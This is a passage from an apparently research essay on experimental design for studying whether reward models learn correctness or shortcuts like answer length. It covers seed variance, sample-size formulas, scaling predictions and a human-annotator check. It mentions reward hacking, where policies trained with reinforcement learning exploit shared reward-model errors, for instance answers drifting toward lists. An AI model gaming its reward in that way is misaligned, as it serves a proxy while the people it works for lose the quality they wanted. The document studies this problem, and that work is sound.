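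Agreement between seeds would not be enough to support the optimists. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on several reward models and found errors that the models shared. For example, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in one human preference dataset were lists. After reinforcement learning against three of the five reward models, or against the average of all five, about half the answers were lists. Models can agree because they all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. Measuring the policy's true reward would reveal this kind of error.

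Because the missing-feature view may hold for competition problems and not for school arithmetic, the experimenter should report the two kinds of problem separately.

### How many test pairs and how many training runs

Suppose a reward model picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and we want to distinguish this from the 50% of a model with no preference. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of pairs is

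n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% detection rate, which is why the design uses about 800 pairs of each kind. But this calculation is about a single reward model. To learn about networks of 8 billion parameters, or about training data with 1% conflict pairs, we have to train several models in the same way and see how much they differ. Test pairs cost much less than training runs, so it is tempting to report a precise measurement of one model as though it were a precise estimate for all models trained that way. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a single training run as the unit of replication and groups repeated measurements of the same run in its analysis.

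Training runs can differ widely on conflict cases. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT network 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. On the most variable group of conflict examples in HANS, the challenge set from the section on model size, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

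Reward models show the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fitted each one to the same preference data five times. Within each task and size, the standard deviation of accuracy on familiar data was at most 1.2 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, at every size. Reward models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less. Scores varied even when the reward models shared a frozen network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on the same data, using one frozen Gemma network with 2 billion parameters. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, which is a standard deviation of about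 2 points.

We can't predict the spread from one setting to another:

- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and found variances in accuracy from 0.07 on one task to 18.22 on another, or standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 points.

- *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five seeds. Their scores on RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011 overall but by 0.072 on one part of it, which the paper links to subtle differences in preference.

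- In speech models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37 when the training data rose from 100 to 460 hours, and shrank at 960 hours. Training for more epochs did not reduce it.

- *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is a counterexample. Five fine-tunes on different samples from one pool of documents gave remarkably similar results, although this was one setting on one model.

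The experimenter therefore has to measure the spread in every part of the grid, and a few seeds give only a rough estimate. When training barely changed their models' accuracy, Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed the training data and built five new collections. They retrained one configuration with new seeds only after that. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range larger than any difference they had been interpreting. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with three runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28.

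To compare two settings, the number of runs needed in each is

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference we want to detect, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. With McCoy and colleagues' 12 points, detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 6 runs per setting, and 10 points takes 23. (Small samples need slightly more, because the experimenter must also estimate σ.) With five seeds, the design can detect a difference of about 21 points between two single settings.

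A grid does better than this because every run contributes to several comparisons. Among models trained without conflict pairs, 30 have 1 billion parameters and 30 have 70 billion, across both families, three label counts and five seeds. Comparing those groups can detect a difference of about 9 points. The spread between seeds should also shrink if the models converge on one feature. In McCoy and colleagues' data, it was no more than 2 points on the types of example where average accuracy was at least 96%. A large spread would be informative too, because the underdetermination view predicts it.

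More seeds can't fix one weakness of the design. Companies usually release one pretrained network per size, so a difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models could come partly from the luck of two pretraining runs. The uncertainty in a setting's average accuracy is roughly

SE² = σ_pre² / P + σ_run² / (P × F) + 2,500 / n,

where P is the number of pretraining runs, F the number of reward models trained from each, n the number of test pairs, and all errors are in percentage points. Take σ_run = 12, n = 780 and, for illustration, σ_pre = 8. One pretraining run with 5 reward models gives an error of 9.8 points. Raising the 5 to 100 only brings it down to 8.3, while five pretraining runs with one reward model each give 6.7.

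Few teams can afford five pretraining runs at 70 billion parameters. A cheaper option is to estimate σ_pre at small sizes with the 15 T5 networks that Eisenstein and colleagues released. Including two model families in the grid helps a little, because a trend that appears in both is less likely to be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning also adds randomness. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which repeated its training across eleven data mixtures, three base models and three seeds, suggests that this happens because the model samples its own responses during training, so two runs on identical data can produce different responses and receive different rewards. To separate this randomness from differences between reward models, the experimenter can train three policies on each of about 20 reward models and one on each of the rest. Averaging across seeds also helps.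 *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that cognitive biases varied moderately across three seeds, but their averages correlated strongly with the biases of the fully fine-tuned model.

### Objections to the design

**A coded reward differs from human preferences.** People care about qualities that no program can check, and their errors are not random. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached more negative conclusions about combining reward models than an earlier study that used synthetic labels. They also found that a judge model trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a general language model not trained on those data.

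If reward models follow padding even when the labels depend only on correctness, human labels that also favour length are unlikely to fix the problem. But people compare all kinds of answers and so produce some conflict pairs by accident, which means that failure with no conflict pairs doesn't prove that reward models trained on real data fail. Success at 70 billion parameters wouldn't prove that they can learn correctness from biased annotators either. The experimenter can test the effect of bias at little expense by repeating part of the grid with a simulated judge who, as in the first section's worked example, picks the longer answer on 60% of conflict pairs. Only a model with a strong prior for correctness would still favour the correct answers on those pairs.

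**A planted shortcut may be easier to ignore than a natural one.** The program inserts one clear cue, padding, in a known share of pairs, while real preference data contain many cues at once. Liu and colleagues, who developed DynaCF, name length, formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases. *One Bias After Another* measured a weak sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles. A network might learn to ignore one strong cue and still respond to many weak ones.

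This objection is harder to answer. Using length helps, since it is a natural shortcut that the experimenter merely controls. Another arm could use writing style, with one language model writing the right answer in most pairs and a different model writing it in the conflict pairs. The experimenter would then know the counterexample fraction without having to define the style. Neither arm would detect a habit like the lists above, which were equally common in preferred and rejected responses. To look for such habits, the experimenter should compare each trained policy's answers with those of its starting point and examine any pattern that has become much more common.

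**Affordable sizes may not predict the largest.** The grid covers a seventyfold range, which is wider than most of the comparisons in the section on model size, but developers may soon use reward models beyond it, and the earlier example of the bets showed that trends can reverse. The best available response is to predict and then check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters need 2,000, 650 and 200 conflict pairs to match their controls. These points lie close to the power law

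K = 2,000 × N^(−0.54),

with N in billions, which predicts about 50 conflict pairs at 1,000 billion. The experimenter publishes that number and trains one model of that size, if anyone will pay for it. A result near 50 would support the cautious optimists, who expect the need for conflict pairs to shrink but not vanish. If the model needed none, the strong version of the optimists' view would gain support. An optimist who names no size at which shortcuts should disappear is protecting the view from any test, and Platt would have refused to call it a theory.

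### A smaller check with human annotators

The objection about coded rewards deserves a direct test. A small one is enough, because it only has to show whether the grid's results carry over to tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, such as explaining a hospital leaflet to a worried relative. It should collect both people's quick choices and their considered ones.

Annotators first quickly compare 5,000 ordinary pairs of answers, with one judgement per pair, as in normal data collection. The experimenter uses those labels to train 20 reward models, with five seeds for each of the 1- and 70-billion-parameter networks in both families. The experimenter then writes 800 test pairs in which the longer answer has a flaw that matters, such as ignoring the question the relative asked. Sixty people choose between the answers quickly, and sixty others take as long as they like and write down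 a reason before choosing. Each person judges 40 pairs, so every pair gets three quick and three considered judgements.

The number of people matters for the same reason as the number of training runs. Someone who likes long answers will favour them again and again, so 40 judgements from one person carry less information than 40 from different people. If judgements by the same person correlate at 0.05, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

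1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95.

The 780 independent judgements in the earlier calculation become about 2,300, which 60 people can supply by making 40 judgements each, for a total of 2,400. If a quick judgement takes one minute and a considered one takes five, the whole check takes about 320 hours of annotators' time.

The informative pairs are those where the quick and considered majorities differ. If they differ on a fifth of the pairs, there are 160 such pairs, enough to detect a preference about 11 percentage points away from an even split. A majority from three votes is unreliable, so the experimenter should collect more votes on these pairs before using them. If the 70-billion-parameter models match the considered judgements more often than the small models do, scale is moving the reward towards what people endorse. If they match the quick judgements more often, the larger models have become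 better at reproducing annotators' habits. If the large models did best in the grid but match the quick judgements here, the coded reward has left out the kind of error that matters with people, and nobody should apply the grid's conclusion to reward models trained on human labels.
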